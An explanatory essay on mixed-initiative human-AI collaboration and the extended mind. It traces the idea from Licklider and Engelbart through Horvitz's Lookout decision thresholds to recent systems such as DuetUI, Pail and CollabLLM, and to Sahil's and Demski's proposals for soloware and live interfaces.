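# Close human-AI collaboration and the extended mind: shared tools, recursive tool-building, dependence and autonomy

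## What do mixed-initiative interaction, co-design and the extended mind mean?

Close human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system continually exchange contributions, either may take the lead, and together they change the tools they work with. Engineers have written about versions of it since 1960, mostly as human-computer interaction. Philosophers came to it through the extended mind thesis, which holds that things outside the body can sometimes be parts of a person's mind. The two groups use different terms, but both describe a person and a machine working so closely that it becomes hard to tell whose thinking produced the result.

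### The terms

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine can start an action, ask a question or take over a step. For example, a driver asks her car's navigation system for a route. Halfway there, the system detects a traffic jam and proposes another road. She ignores the proposal because she wants to stop for petrol, and the system works out a new route from wherever she ends up. A vending machine is not mixed-initiative, because it does nothing until somebody presses a button.

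Researchers have never agreed on a single definition of mixed-initiative interaction. In their survey *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang and Arkin (2015) trace the term to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a teaching program that kept up a dialogue with students. They also say that initiative is mixed only when each party has the authority to take it from the other. Many systems fail this condition, such as a robot whose operator can override it but which can never override the operator, or a chatbot that only answers.

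Co-design means that a person and an AI jointly shape an artefact, including the software they are working in. In design research, the word more often means designing a product together with its future users. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant for a household budget spreadsheet, accept its suggestion of a column for irregular bills, and then have it move the totals to where she looks first. Co-design changes the tool she uses afterwards, whereas ordinary use leaves it mostly unchanged.

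Coupling is two-way influence between a person and a tool. It is tighter the more often, quickly and deeply each changes what the other does next. A telephone call couples two people more tightly than letters do, because either can change the other's direction mid-sentence. Frequency and depth can vary independently. A spelling checker interrupts a writer every few seconds but changes almost nothing she has to say, while one conversation a year with an old teacher may change a career.

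Augmentation is the use of a machine to extend what a person can do, as an electric bicycle does for its rider. Automation replaces the person's part, as a driverless taxi replaces the driver's. The same device can do both for different people. A calculator augments the engineer who uses it to check a bridge design, but it also automated the work of the clerks who used to do her sums.

Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to do a mental task such as remembering or calculating. A shopping list, for example, saves a shopper from having to remember what to buy. *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), does not use the term but gives an example from the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds,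 including the time to choose the button. So players often rotate the shape on the screen, rather than in their heads, to find out whether it will fit.

### From Licklider to the 1990s

The founding text is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, a short paper by the psychologist Licklider (1960). He took the term "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot do without each other. He wanted a similar relationship between people and computers, which he distinguished from two existing arrangements. In one, the person supplies all the initiative and the machine only extends the person's reach or sharpens their sight. In the other, engineers have automated as much as they could, and the remaining operators do what proved too hard to automate.

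The obstacle was time, which Licklider illustrated by asking readers to imagine directing a battle with a computer of the day. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the machine calculates for 47 seconds and prints twenty feet of numbers, which suggest a tactic that still needs to be simulated. By then the battle would be long over. Thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague would require much tighter coupling, and the computer would have to take part earlier, while people are still working out the question.

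His evidence that this would help was thin, as he admitted. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable units. The record covered only one person, and he said he hoped it was not typical. It makes it plausible that clerical work took up much of a scientist's day, but gives little support to his larger hope that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought".

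In Licklider's division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines tested, simulated and plotted. But he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". He also expected machines to eventually outdo the brain in most of its functions. He saw the partnership as temporary, for the period before that, which he thought might last ten years or five hundred.

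Two years later, the engineer Engelbart (1962) considered a larger system in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He defined augmenting someone's intellect as increasing their capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Besides native ability, people bring to such problems physical tools, a language that divides the world into manageable concepts, methods for organising the work, and the training that makes the rest usable. Engelbart treated the trained person and all of these as one system. In his view, augmentation makes the whole system behave more intelligently without changing the person's native intelligence.

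Engelbart insisted on considering the whole system because a small change in one tool affects everything a person does with it. His example is an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copies any earlier passage the writer runs it over. The machine saves some retyping, but a writer who can easily rearrange old text will also start to draft in any order, reassemble the pieces, and keep more elaborate files to draw on. Those files in turn make practical some methods that used to be too much trouble. Engelbart meant to exploit this effect by using each gain in effectiveness to help pursue the next.

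He also described an architect working with a computer "clerk", which is still a good picture of what close work with a machine might look like. The architect tries out a building on a screen three feet across and adjusts it as the clerk redraws the hillside. When he checks the windows for glare, the clerk works out that one of them will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. His lists of specifications grow into a linked record of the thinking behind the design, which another architect can load and add to. This falls short of co-design in today's sense in one respect, because the architect changes the building but never the clerk. The clerk also hardly ever starts an exchange.

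In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether software should take the initiative. One camp wanted software "agents" that would watch users and act for them. The other wanted better ways for users to do things themselves through direct manipulation, such as dragging a file into a folder. Marti Hearst's 1999 introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues, presented the mixed approach as a possible bridge, with the person and the computer each contributing what they are best suited to at the most appropriate time. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described a working program called Lookout, which read a user's incoming email for signs of a meeting. Depending on how likely it was that the user wanted help, and how bad a wrong guess would be, Lookout waited, asked, or opened the calendar. The paper's twelve design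 principles included keeping a memory of recent interactions, so that the user could refer back to them, and continuing to learn by watching the user.

Chu-Carroll and Brown's *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* distinguishes taking the lead in a conversation from taking the lead in the task. In one example, a student wants to take a course on language processing to meet a requirement. An adviser who replies that the student lacks the prerequisite takes the lead in the conversation. If she adds that the student should take distributed programming instead, she also takes the lead in the task, because she is now making the plan. When the researchers labelled transcripts in which a "manager" and a "system" planned rail shipments, different parties held the two leads in about a quarter of the turns.

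Three coders agreed only weakly on who led the task. Their kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.57, and the usual rule of thumb is that even tentative conclusions require at least 0.67. Chu-Carroll and Brown point out that kappa is less reliable when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here. Still, the coders could read a transcript at leisure, and someone in the middle of a working day may be no better at telling who is leading.

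### A notebook and a tool that answers back

According to the extended mind thesis, a tool that someone works with closely can count as part of them. Clark and Chalmers argue that if something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he looks up a museum's address, they say, he already believed the address before he opened the notebook, just as other people believe things they remember but aren't thinking about. The thesis requires that Otto consistently use and trust the notebook, and many philosophers reject it even with these conditions.

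Otto's notebook holds what he wrote and stays as he left it. An AI assistant composes sentences that nobody stored in it, selects what to bring up and when, and may answer the same question differently next week, perhaps because the company that runs it has changed the model. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who wrote down 51st Street for a museum that is on 53rd, so his notebook sends him to the wrong street every time. An assistant might catch such a mistake, but it might also introduce one.

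The assistant might still count as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that another thinker could be part of one's mind, such as a spouse, a secretary or a collaborator, provided there is enough trust, reliance and ready access. But a spouse is a person who shares one's life and has reasons to care how it goes, and the assistant falls somewhere between the spouse and the notebook without closely matching either.

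### One researcher, three degrees of coupling

Suppose Ruth, a hydrologist who studies river floods, has an AI assistant that remembers her projects, interrupts her with suggestions and rewrites her software when she asks. How tightly she and the assistant are coupled depends on how she works with it.

She might consult the assistant only twice a day, for example to ask which statistical test suits a short rainfall record, and close the window once she has read the answer. She starts every exchange and offloads only a little searching. If the assistant became unavailable, she would lose part of an afternoon.

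Or Ruth might draft a paper while the assistant edits the same file. It flags a paragraph that contradicts one of her tables, she rewrites the paragraph, and it adjusts the table's caption. She asks for a shorter introduction, dislikes the result and restores half of her own. Each now responds to what the other just did, and either can take the initiative. The coupling is fairly tight, but it ends when the paper is finished, and her software hasn't changed.

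In constant exchange, the assistant runs all day. It has recorded that Ruth excluded one river gauge in March because of a faulty sensor, and it interrupts when the same gauge turns up in a new dataset. When she complains that her plotting program hides the uncertainty in her estimates, the assistant rewrites the program. The new plots show a pattern among the small tributaries that she would never have looked for. This changes her next question, which leads to another request about the program. This is co-design, and it goes beyond Licklider's division of labor, which left hypotheses to people. Jiang and Arkin divide a task into setting the goal, planning and execution. Ruth would probably say that she still sets the goals, though her latest one came from a plot the assistant designed.

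If she lost the assistant at this stage, she would also lose the reasons behind months of decisions, and nobody left would know how her program works. Clark and Chalmers describe a coupled system this way: removing the outside component reduces competence, as removing part of the brain would. Tight coupling means that each side strongly affects the other, which could be good or bad for her.

Arguments about people like Ruth often mix several questions. The first is whether engineers can build an assistant that, for instance, tells a useful interruption from a maddening one or changes her program without breaking it. If they can, the second is whether the gains compound, with each improved tool making the next one easier to build, or level off after a few good months. Even steady compounding would not settle the third question, which is how the arrangement affects her skill at reading raw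 data, her beliefs about rivers and her capacity to work alone if she has to. The last is who controls the assistant, since someone other than Ruth may be able to read its memory of her unpublished work, alter how it behaves or switch it off.

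## How do a person and an AI share the initiative?

An assistant that can start an exchange has more chances to help, but it will sometimes interrupt at a bad moment. Horvitz built Lookout, a program that offered to schedule meetings it found in a user's email, and treated each offer as a bet on what the user wanted. His rule for deciding when to make an offer is still useful, though language models complicate it in ways he didn't have to consider.

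### Acting, asking or waiting

Each time a user opened a message, Lookout estimated the probability, p, that she had a particular goal, in this case checking her calendar or making an appointment. It could then open the calendar itself, ask her whether she wanted it, or do nothing. Each option has one value to her if she has the goal and another if she doesn't. The option's expected utility is the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each case is:

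- EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)
- EU(ask) = p × u(ask, goal) + (1 − p) × u(ask, no goal)
- EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

Lookout takes the option with the highest expected utility.

Say that opening the calendar is worth 1 to the user if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't. A question is worth 0.85 if she wants the calendar, because answering takes a moment, and 0.7 if she doesn't. Waiting is worth 0.4 if she wants the calendar, because she can still open it by hand, and 1 if she doesn't. The formulas become:

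- EU(act) = p
- EU(ask) = 0.7 + 0.15p
- EU(wait) = 1 − 0.6p

Waiting and asking are equally good where 1 − 0.6p = 0.7 + 0.15p, which gives p = 0.40. Asking and acting are equally good where 0.7 + 0.15p = p, which gives p ≈ 0.82. So Lookout should wait below 0.40, ask between 0.40 and 0.82, and open the calendar above 0.82. If it couldn't ask, it would have to switch from waiting to acting at 0.625, where more than a third of its actions would be unwanted.

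Each threshold depends on how much the user loses if the more forward option turns out to be unneeded, and how much she gains if it is needed:

threshold = loss ÷ (loss + gain)

Asking rather than waiting has a loss of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and a gain of 0.85 − 0.4 = 0.45, so the threshold for asking is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.45) = 0.40.

The loss grows when interruptions are more disruptive. Suppose the user is deep in a report, so that an unneeded question is worth only 0.5. Lookout now waits until p reaches 0.53 before asking. Oddly, it also starts acting without asking at 0.77 instead of 0.82, because the value of asking has fallen while the value of opening an unwanted calendar has not changed. Few people absorbed in a report would want that, so the designer also has to lower the value of an unneeded action. Lowering it to −0.3, for example, raises the threshold for acting to 0.84. If the user is instead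 in a hurry, so that waiting when she wants help is worth only 0.1, Lookout should start asking at 0.29.

| Situation | Asks above | Acts above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.82 |
| Absorbed in other work, only questions cost more | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Absorbed in other work, questions and actions both cost more | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| In a hurry | 0.29 | 0.82 |

Horvitz let users set the values or just the thresholds. Much of the rest of Lookout's design made wrong guesses less disruptive. If the program couldn't determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the user to choose. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. It also delayed its offers, because Horvitz had timed several users and found that they spent more time reading longer messages before they were ready to open the calendar. He described no experiment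 on whether people got more done with Lookout than without it, so the paper is best read as an argument about design.

### What language models change

Lookout offered one service and had to guess about only one goal. A language model can answer almost any request in countless ways, so nobody can list the possible goals in advance and put a value on each outcome.

Uncertainty can also lie in the details of a request. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a function that splits a text file into words. A standard model wrote one straight away, but it also converted the text to lower case and removed common words such as "the", which the user hadn't requested. The probability that the user wanted a function was close to 1, so writing one looked safe, but the model got smaller details wrong that it hadn't asked about.

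A model can also write the interface through which the user replies. Lookout had to work within Microsoft's existing calendar, whereas a newer system can generate sliders, filters and buttons for the task at hand. In a workshop proposal, *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu (2025) argue that better algorithms alone won't stop language models from producing false statements and unpredictable output. They want interfaces that combine automation with direct manipulation.

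### DuetUI: steering by using the page

For *DuetUI*, Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) first asked 12 people to design their ideal interface for planning a trip and for moving to a new city. All 12 worked out what they wanted in stages, and all wanted control to pass back and forth between them and the AI. One wanted recommendations at the start, when she had no idea what she was doing, but expected to take the lead once she had a plan.

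The system that came out of this, DuetUI, keeps a plan of the task and a page that displays the plan. A user might type that she wants to visit Barcelona. DuetUI asks a few questions, splits the trip into parts such as flights, accommodation and a daily itinerary, and generates a page for each stage of the work. After that, a typical cycle goes like this:

1. The user opens the accommodation section and filters for bed and breakfasts. DuetUI adds the click to a log, which also contains its own earlier actions.
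2. A language model reads the log alongside the current plan, infers that she now wants only bed and breakfasts, and rewrites that part of the plan.
3. Another component fetches listings to match.
4. A further model compares the new plan with the page and redesigns the page to suit, for example by replacing a plain list with cards that have large photographs.
5. The system draws the new page, and her next click starts the cycle again.

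Xu and colleagues call steps 2 and 3 the Task Loop and steps 4 and 5 the Interface Loop. The user can also change the plan by dragging "find accommodation" ahead of "plan daily itinerary". In Horvitz's terms, her clicks are evidence about her goal, and providing it takes her little extra effort because she would have clicked on something anyway. DuetUI can often skip the question that Lookout would have asked.

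In the user study, 24 people each did three everyday tasks with DuetUI and the same three with Stitch, a Google tool that generates interfaces from a chat. They rated DuetUI 73.7 out of 100 for usability and Stitch 63.5. With DuetUI, they spent 20 seconds per task on prompts instead of 49, and went through about seven rounds of exchange instead of two or three. They also reported a stronger sense of control.

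According to the paper's abstract, DuetUI improves task efficiency, and participants did rate it as more efficient. But they took about as long with both systems, 188 seconds with DuetUI and 195 with Stitch, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p-value = 0.55). Their overall mental workload didn't differ significantly either. DuetUI seems to have replaced typing with clicking, which people liked, while saving them little or no time.

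It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the loop. Stitch only designs an interface, while DuetUI also produces a finished itinerary, and one participant preferred DuetUI for that reason. Xu and colleagues tested the loop more fairly in their technical evaluation, where they ran DuetUI with and without it on ten tasks with simulated users. Two experts gave the full version 4.11 out of 5 and the version without the loop 3.80, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With the loop, DuetUI produced more of the items that a professional designer had listed as necessary. It also produced more items that she hadn't listed, some of which the experts thought useful.

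The external services in the study were also simulated, so the flights and hotels weren't real. Participants who noticed took the invented details for mistakes, and one said they had destroyed her trust in the system. Another compared the system's more forward suggestions to an "impatient customer service agent".

### Pail: bringing hidden decisions into view

While DuetUI infers what users want from what they do, the programming environment Pail shows users what the model has decided on their behalf. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code Generation*, built Pail after watching people make small interactive programs with ordinary chatbots. As the chats grew longer, both the people and the models lost track of earlier decisions. The chatbots also made choices that people noticed only when the effects were visible.

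Pail puts a panel beside the chat and the code. The panel lists questions about the design, requirements the user has confirmed, terms the user and the model both use, and decisions the model has made without asking. For example, a programmer might want a game to help her five-year-old learn to read. The model suggests that the child drag words onto pictures, and the panel lists this as an implicit decision with alternatives next to it. The programmer knows her child struggles with dragging, so she clicks "Try" beside "tap to select", and Pail rewrites the code. A "Revert" button restores the old version.

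Eleven people tried Pail on tasks of this kind, and ten found the panel useful. All eleven came across at least one new alternative that influenced their design. Some picked options from the lists and hardly used the chat, because picking was easier than writing a message.

Nearly all of them also complained of too much information. They could cope with the panel when they stopped to read it, but after they clicked "Try" or made a request, the chat, the code and the panel all changed at once and they didn't know where to look. One said of the questions, "I'm not gonna read it every time." Experienced programmers lost track of the code as quickly as anyone else, though they found it easier to catch up. Participants also mostly ignored Pail's explanations of its suggestions, since trying a suggestion took less effort than judging the reasons for it.

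The study had no comparison group, and the researchers encouraged people to use the panel, so the results can't show that Pail leads to better programs. They do suggest a weakness in Horvitz's rule, which evaluates each offer separately. A dozen suggestions may each be worth a glance but still be too many together, because looking at each one leaves less attention for the rest.

### Assistants that speak up unasked

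Much of the research on unrequested help has studied programmers. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Mozannar and Zhu (2024) tested a chat assistant that offered programming suggestions automatically, and reported significant benefits that depended on details of the design. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as they worked on their own projects with an assistant that offered to improve the quality of their code. This field study had no control group, and two of its four authors work for JetBrains, which makes the editor used in the study.

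The assistant offered help unprompted when a developer gave it an ambiguous instruction, rejected one of its edits, or committed code (saved finished work to the project's history). It made 229 offers. Developers opened 52 per cent of those that came after a commit and 46 per cent of those that followed an ambiguous instruction. After a rejected edit, they opened only 31 per cent and dismissed 62 per cent. One developer compared these offers to advertising. The rates barely changed over the five days, so developers apparently didn't warm to the badly timed offers as they got used to them.

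Opening an offer shows only that a developer looked at it. 27 per cent of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47 per cent felt comfortable accepting them. Even so, 66 per cent thought the assistant helped them finish tasks faster.

Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a piece of suggested code when the assistant had started the conversation, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. They interpret this as a sign that well-timed help fits what the developer already has in mind. But the suggestions were not assigned at random, and developers may start the conversation themselves when they have harder problems, which would produce the same gap. The measure also leaves out time lost to offers that developers dismissed, so the total effect on their attention remains unknown.

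The pattern fits Horvitz's idea that how disruptive an interruption is depends on what the user is doing. A developer who has just committed her code is at a natural break, whereas one who has just rejected an edit usually has something else in mind. The code editor can easily detect both events, which makes programming a favourable case for timing interruptions.

Writing has fewer clear breaks. Participants in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) judged the timing of a suggestion more by whether it matched what they were trying to do at that moment than by the event that had triggered it. They were more tolerant of suggestions that first appeared as small tags and faded if ignored. Small tags make a wrong guess less disruptive, much as Lookout's apologetic exit did.

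People also differ in how much initiative they welcome. In Kuo and colleagues' study, one developer wanted a review after every commit, while another found it annoying to keep dismissing the offers. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites earlier research in which people's openness to initiative also varied with what they were doing and who they were with, and concludes that no single fixed rule will suit everyone. Users could set the thresholds themselves, as they could in Lookout, but they would have to know their preferences in advance and keep adjusting the settings.

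### Assistants that watch, listen and remember

Companies now sell glasses with cameras and microphones, assistants that hold spoken conversations in real time, and chatbots that keep notes from one conversation to the next. Such systems could take part in far more of a person's day than a code editor can, and they also have far more chances to interrupt.

Lookout had to guess only once per email, whereas an assistant that checked every ten seconds whether to speak would make 2,880 decisions in an eight-hour day. If its user wanted help at ten of those moments, and it caught nine of them but spoke up wrongly at 1 per cent of the others, it would interrupt her about 29 times for nothing. Roughly three in four of its interruptions would be unwelcome, even though it was right 99 per cent of the time.

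Good timing is also harder in a live conversation. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 16 people used SpotMe, an assistant that takes in more than text, and 13 of them rated its timing at least 5 out of 7. But one participant felt "pressure" and self-consciousness when it responded while she was still forming a thought, another found that it answered before he had finished thinking, and a third wanted it to look further ahead. High average ratings can hide moments like these, which may matter more than the average to someone who is trying to think.

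Asking first doesn't always solve the problem. *ProAgent* (2025) describes an assistant that uses sensor data to infer what is happening around its user. Twenty people compared its help with that of simpler systems. They preferred concrete information, such as a suggestion for where to eat, and found it less useful when a system mostly asked whether they needed help. A user who is asked "Do you need help?" still has to do the thinking, so the question is worth less than the 0.85 in the worked example. The researchers also concluded that proactive assistants need to separate real interest from accidental cues, since somebody who walks past a restaurant may not be hungry. But 90 per cent of the participants had never used a proactive assistant before, so these were first impressions and might change with longer use.

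Memory should improve an assistant's guesses and spare the user some questions. But long conversations still cause problems. One developer in Kuo and colleagues' study reported that in long chats the assistant began to repeat its plan without carrying it out. Remembering more can also cause problems when circumstances change. In the DuetUI study, one person decided partway through to adopt a cat instead of a dog, and another decided to take the train instead of flying. Both pressed a button to regenerate the interface rather than trying to correct the system's earlier assumptions through conversation.

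### Training a model to collaborate

Chatbots tend to answer rather than ask partly because of how companies train them. Human raters, or a model that imitates them, usually score each reply by itself. A full answer looks more helpful than a question, even if the question would have led to a better result later in the conversation.

Wu and colleagues changed what the training rewards. Their method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by what happens afterwards. For each possible reply, a second language model plays the user, with a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue the conversation for a few turns. The method then scores the whole conversation:

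score = task success − length penalty + engagement

Task success measures how well the final document, program or answer matches a reference or passes its tests. The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to a limit of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. A reply's value is its average score over the simulated continuations, and training makes replies with higher values more likely. This serves much the same purpose as Horvitz's comparison of asking with acting, except that nobody has to write down the value of each outcome for each goal.

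The request to split a text file into words shows the difference. A judge that considered only the immediate reply rated the finished function, with its unrequested steps, above a question about the user's preferences. When the evaluation extended two turns ahead, the question scored much higher than the function, because the answer to it led to a correct program.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 online workers write a short document with one of three assistants: the original model, the same model with an instruction to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher with CollabLLM. People also finished 10.4 per cent sooner than with the original model and 15.6 per cent sooner than with the model told to ask questions, which kept asking unnecessary ones. So training worked better than instructions here. However, the participants rated their own documents, and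 some complained that CollabLLM made them repeat information.

A separate test used questions that were either clear or ambiguous, and recorded whether each model asked for clarification:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% |
| CollabLLM | 53% | 28% |

CollabLLM asked questions much more often, both when it needed to and when it didn't. On average it chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent for the original model, so it did get somewhat better at telling when to ask. But a large part of the change is a lower threshold for asking. Whether that is an improvement depends on how disruptive a needless question is, and it is more disruptive for someone in the middle of a difficult paragraph than for a worker paid to talk to an assistant. Both comparison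 models date from 2024, so the table is a poor guide to how often current assistants ask.

### Wrong estimates and unfinished goals

Horvitz's rule depends on a good estimate of p. Suppose that Lookout gives a group of messages a probability of 0.9, but users want their calendar for only 60 per cent of them. Its overconfidence leads it to open the calendar, which is the worst of the three options. With the values from the first example, opening the calendar averages 0.6, compared with 0.64 for doing nothing and 0.79 for asking.

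Lookout's training data was a likely source of overconfidence. Horvitz trained its classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of which concerned meetings. Most people's inboxes contain a smaller share, so the estimates will tend to be too high unless somebody corrects for the difference. Lookout could retrain itself on each user's email, which should have reduced the error over time. Reducing such errors is harder for an assistant with an open-ended list of possible goals, because it may rarely see the same situation twice.

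A more accurate estimate won't help if the user hasn't formed the goal yet. The rule assumes that she either wants something or doesn't, and that the system has to find out which. In a scenario that Xu and colleagues use to introduce DuetUI, a traveller skips the question about his budget because he has no idea what it should be. He settles on about €1,000 only after seeing some prices, so at the start the system had no budget to estimate. A participant in their first study said that seeing something might give her different ideas. Similarly, a Pail user who tried to link air conditioning to climate change with a bar chart began to doubt that a chart could convince anybody of the connection, and wondered whether to show a different one.

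In such cases a question is less useful than the rule implies, because the user can't answer it. Showing her a draft may help more, but the draft also influences what she ends up wanting. In a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, people using ordinary chatbots tended to stay close to the first solution they saw. An assistant that offers only one version of an itinerary or a program therefore helps set the standard by which the user later judges the result. She may end up satisfied with something she wouldn't have chosen from a wider selection, and her satisfaction rating won't show that.

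CollabLLM's training has the same limitation. The simulated user has one hidden goal from the beginning, and for writing tasks the score depends on how closely the final text resembles an existing article. This teaches a model to discover what a user already wants, but gives it little reason to help her work out what she wants or to notice that she has changed her mind.

A designer could extend the rule by adding a fourth option, showing a few quick drafts that the user can easily discard. Lookout did something similar when it opened the right week and let the user pick the day, and Pail does it with "Try" and "Revert". The designer would need to estimate the expected utility of showing drafts, taking into account the effort of looking at them. Pail's users, who had more alternatives than they could read, would probably rate that effort as quite high.

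## What do advocates of closely coupled human-AI tools propose?

DuetUI and Pail help a person and an AI take turns working in a program whose basic design someone else has chosen. Some AI safety researchers and software designers want to go further by having AI build and adjust software to fit how each person works, while people do more of the thinking themselves.

Sahil Kulshrestha, a researcher who publishes as Sahil, proposes the most ambitious version. Many readers have found his posts hard to follow, so Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people want), wrote an introduction called *What, if not agency?* (September 2025). Demski says it falls between Sahil's thinking and his own, and warns that Sahil, who read it beforehand, might not endorse it.

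### High actuation and co-agency

Demski finds the common view of technology as automation too narrow, because automation needs an earlier activity to replace. Painting didn't automate anything, though photography later automated part of what painters did.

Demski now prefers to think in terms of "high actuation", Sahil's name for his whole research programme. Demski explains the term through examples. Roughly, a medium is high-actuation if people can easily use it to turn a wide range of intentions into results. Paint, for example, lets a skilled artist put almost any colour almost anywhere. It has also become more flexible over time, since making purple once required crushing large numbers of snails.

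Demski applies the same idea to AI. He says researchers usually think of a generally intelligent agent as something you can drop almost anywhere and it will thrive. He proposes aiming instead for co-agency, which is technology you can drop almost anyone into and that person will thrive. An aligned agent would be like a robot superhero who fixes everything, while co-agency would be like a robotic suit that lets you become the superhero. The term is Demski's, but he credits much of the thinking to a researcher who posts as particlemania. Sahil calls the same idea "infrastructure".

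The distinction is harder to apply to real tools. When Ruth's assistant rewrites her plotting program, it does a programmer's job in her place, but it also lets her see patterns in her rivers that she would have missed. A moderator of LessWrong, the forum where the post also appeared, liked the emphasis on empowering people but admitted to often wanting AI to just do the work. The moderator compared AI to hired help, since someone who pays an assistant to handle their paperwork can get more done but may later struggle to do it alone. So whether a tool counts as co-agentic depends on what happens to its user over time, which a designer can't tell from the interface.

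Competition may also discourage companies from building closely coupled tools. The moderator cited an essay by the writer Gwern, who argues that AI systems that act for themselves will tend to outperform those that only advise. If customers mostly pay for finished work, companies will have a reason to build systems that act for themselves, even if closely coupled tools would be better for the customers.

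### The case against the chatbot

According to Demski, Sahil considers the chat window a lazy and dangerous design. A box that accepts any request lets designers avoid working out what a particular job needs. Programming assistants work well because people have put a lot of care into them, while the same models do many other jobs poorly. The danger is that a chatbot seems like a person, so people treat it as one. Sahil proposes the verb "talkize", modelled on "rationalize", for exchanges with ChatGPT, to mark them as an imitation of talking. A commenter asked whether any test could distinguish talkizing from talking, other than checking whether one party is a machine.

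*Sculpted Interaction*, a post about a tool made within Groundless, the community around Sahil's ideas, argues that chat became the standard way to use language models apparently without anyone considering the alternatives. The researchers who first described the AI "assistant" were working on safety, and their paper cites no research on interface design. The post also argues that only the user can judge whether a model's output matches what she really meant, and that a chat window gives her little help with this.

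This history shows that nobody tested chat very carefully, but not that chat works badly. People can use a chatbot without learning anything new, and it handles requests that no designer foresaw. The DuetUI study gives Sahil some support, since its participants preferred clicking on a page made for their task over typing prompts, though they didn't finish much sooner.

In *Live Conversational Threads*, Adiga (2025) makes the stronger claim that treating AI as an answering machine trains people to be passive and eventually helpless. He gives no data for this prediction about people's habits over months or years.

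### Soloware

Now that AI can write programs, one person can have software that nobody else uses. Sahil calls this "soloware". Demski's main example is Ben Vallack, who made a series of videos about replacing Apple's photography software with his own, written with AI help. Demski has made some very basic soloware himself, and suggests "groupware" for programs that serve a small community.

He expects large gains from this, because commercial programs compete for their users' attention and often make it easy to import data but hard to export it. Even a well-meaning company designs for the typical user, whose needs may be quite different from yours. He advises people to write down every frustration with an interface, since they may soon be able to fix it. He also hopes soloware will give people back control over their data and attention, although they will still depend on whichever company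 supplies the model.

Several commenters were less keen. One worried that as people's programs diverged, progress in one would be harder to carry over to others. Another thought custom software would make it harder to trace how things came about and who was responsible. If a popular photo program starts deleting pictures, thousands of people complain and one fix helps them all. If Vallack's program did the same, he might be the only person to notice, and he would have to find the fault himself.

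### Live interfaces: structure made on demand

People with private software still need to exchange their work, which they do today through shared formats. Word processors offer bold, italics and underline, for example, and a writer who invents an "overline" style can't expect it to carry over when pasted into a colleague's document. Adding everyone's inventions to the common format would make it unmanageable.

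Sahil thinks that cheap, fast AI can remove the need for a common format. In what he calls a live interface, AI creates structure when someone needs it and tailors it to the people involved. The writer keeps her overline, and an AI layer shows it to her colleague as an underline or whatever suits his software. Neither of them has to adopt the other's format or even know about it.

He describes websites that would work in a similar way:

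1. The owner of a site publishes instructions instead of finished code. They cover the important information, a proposed layout, access to the site's database and any conditions.
2. A visitor's computer holds her preferences, such as a minimal design with curved shapes, along with some background about what she already knows.
3. When she opens the site, an AI combines the two and produces a page for her.
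4. Another visitor gets a different page from the same instructions.

The same method could apply to books. An economist would write down the results and intuitions she wants to convey, and each reader would get a textbook with examples from his own line of work. Sahil also imagines films made for each viewer. When two friends discussed their films, AI would translate a remark about one into terms that fit the other. In a livestream, AI would replace the faces of people who want privacy with invented faces that keep the mood of the scene.

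None of this is practical at scale yet, and Sahil writes mostly about what people will later take for granted. Sahil compares today's designers to people who knew only the telegraph. Telegraph users could see that long-distance messaging was exciting, but few imagined children attending school by video call, even though video calls are in a sense the same kind of technology made faster, cheaper and richer.

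His larger aim is to change how researchers share ideas, which he calls live theory. AI safety researchers have failed to agree on a formal definition of deception, for example, and he suspects no single definition would cover every case. Under live theory, a researcher would record her insight about deception informally, and AI would turn it into a suitable formal definition for each use. In Adiga's example, a researcher who examines the inside of a model and another who tests its behaviour might need different definitions based on the same insight. Sahil finds a precedent in economics, where Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning developed the idea that inflation results from conflict over relative prices. They worked through it in several models instead of presenting a unified one.

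But shared formats also let people check that they are looking at the same thing. Two researchers who disagree about a case of deception can go back to a shared written definition, but if AI has made each of them her own version, they first have to find out whether the versions differ. Errors can also build up across translations. If each translation preserves the meaning 99 per cent of the time, a document that passes through ten of them has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of arriving intact. The last reader might have no sign that the meaning had changed, whereas an overline that fails to paste is a visible error.

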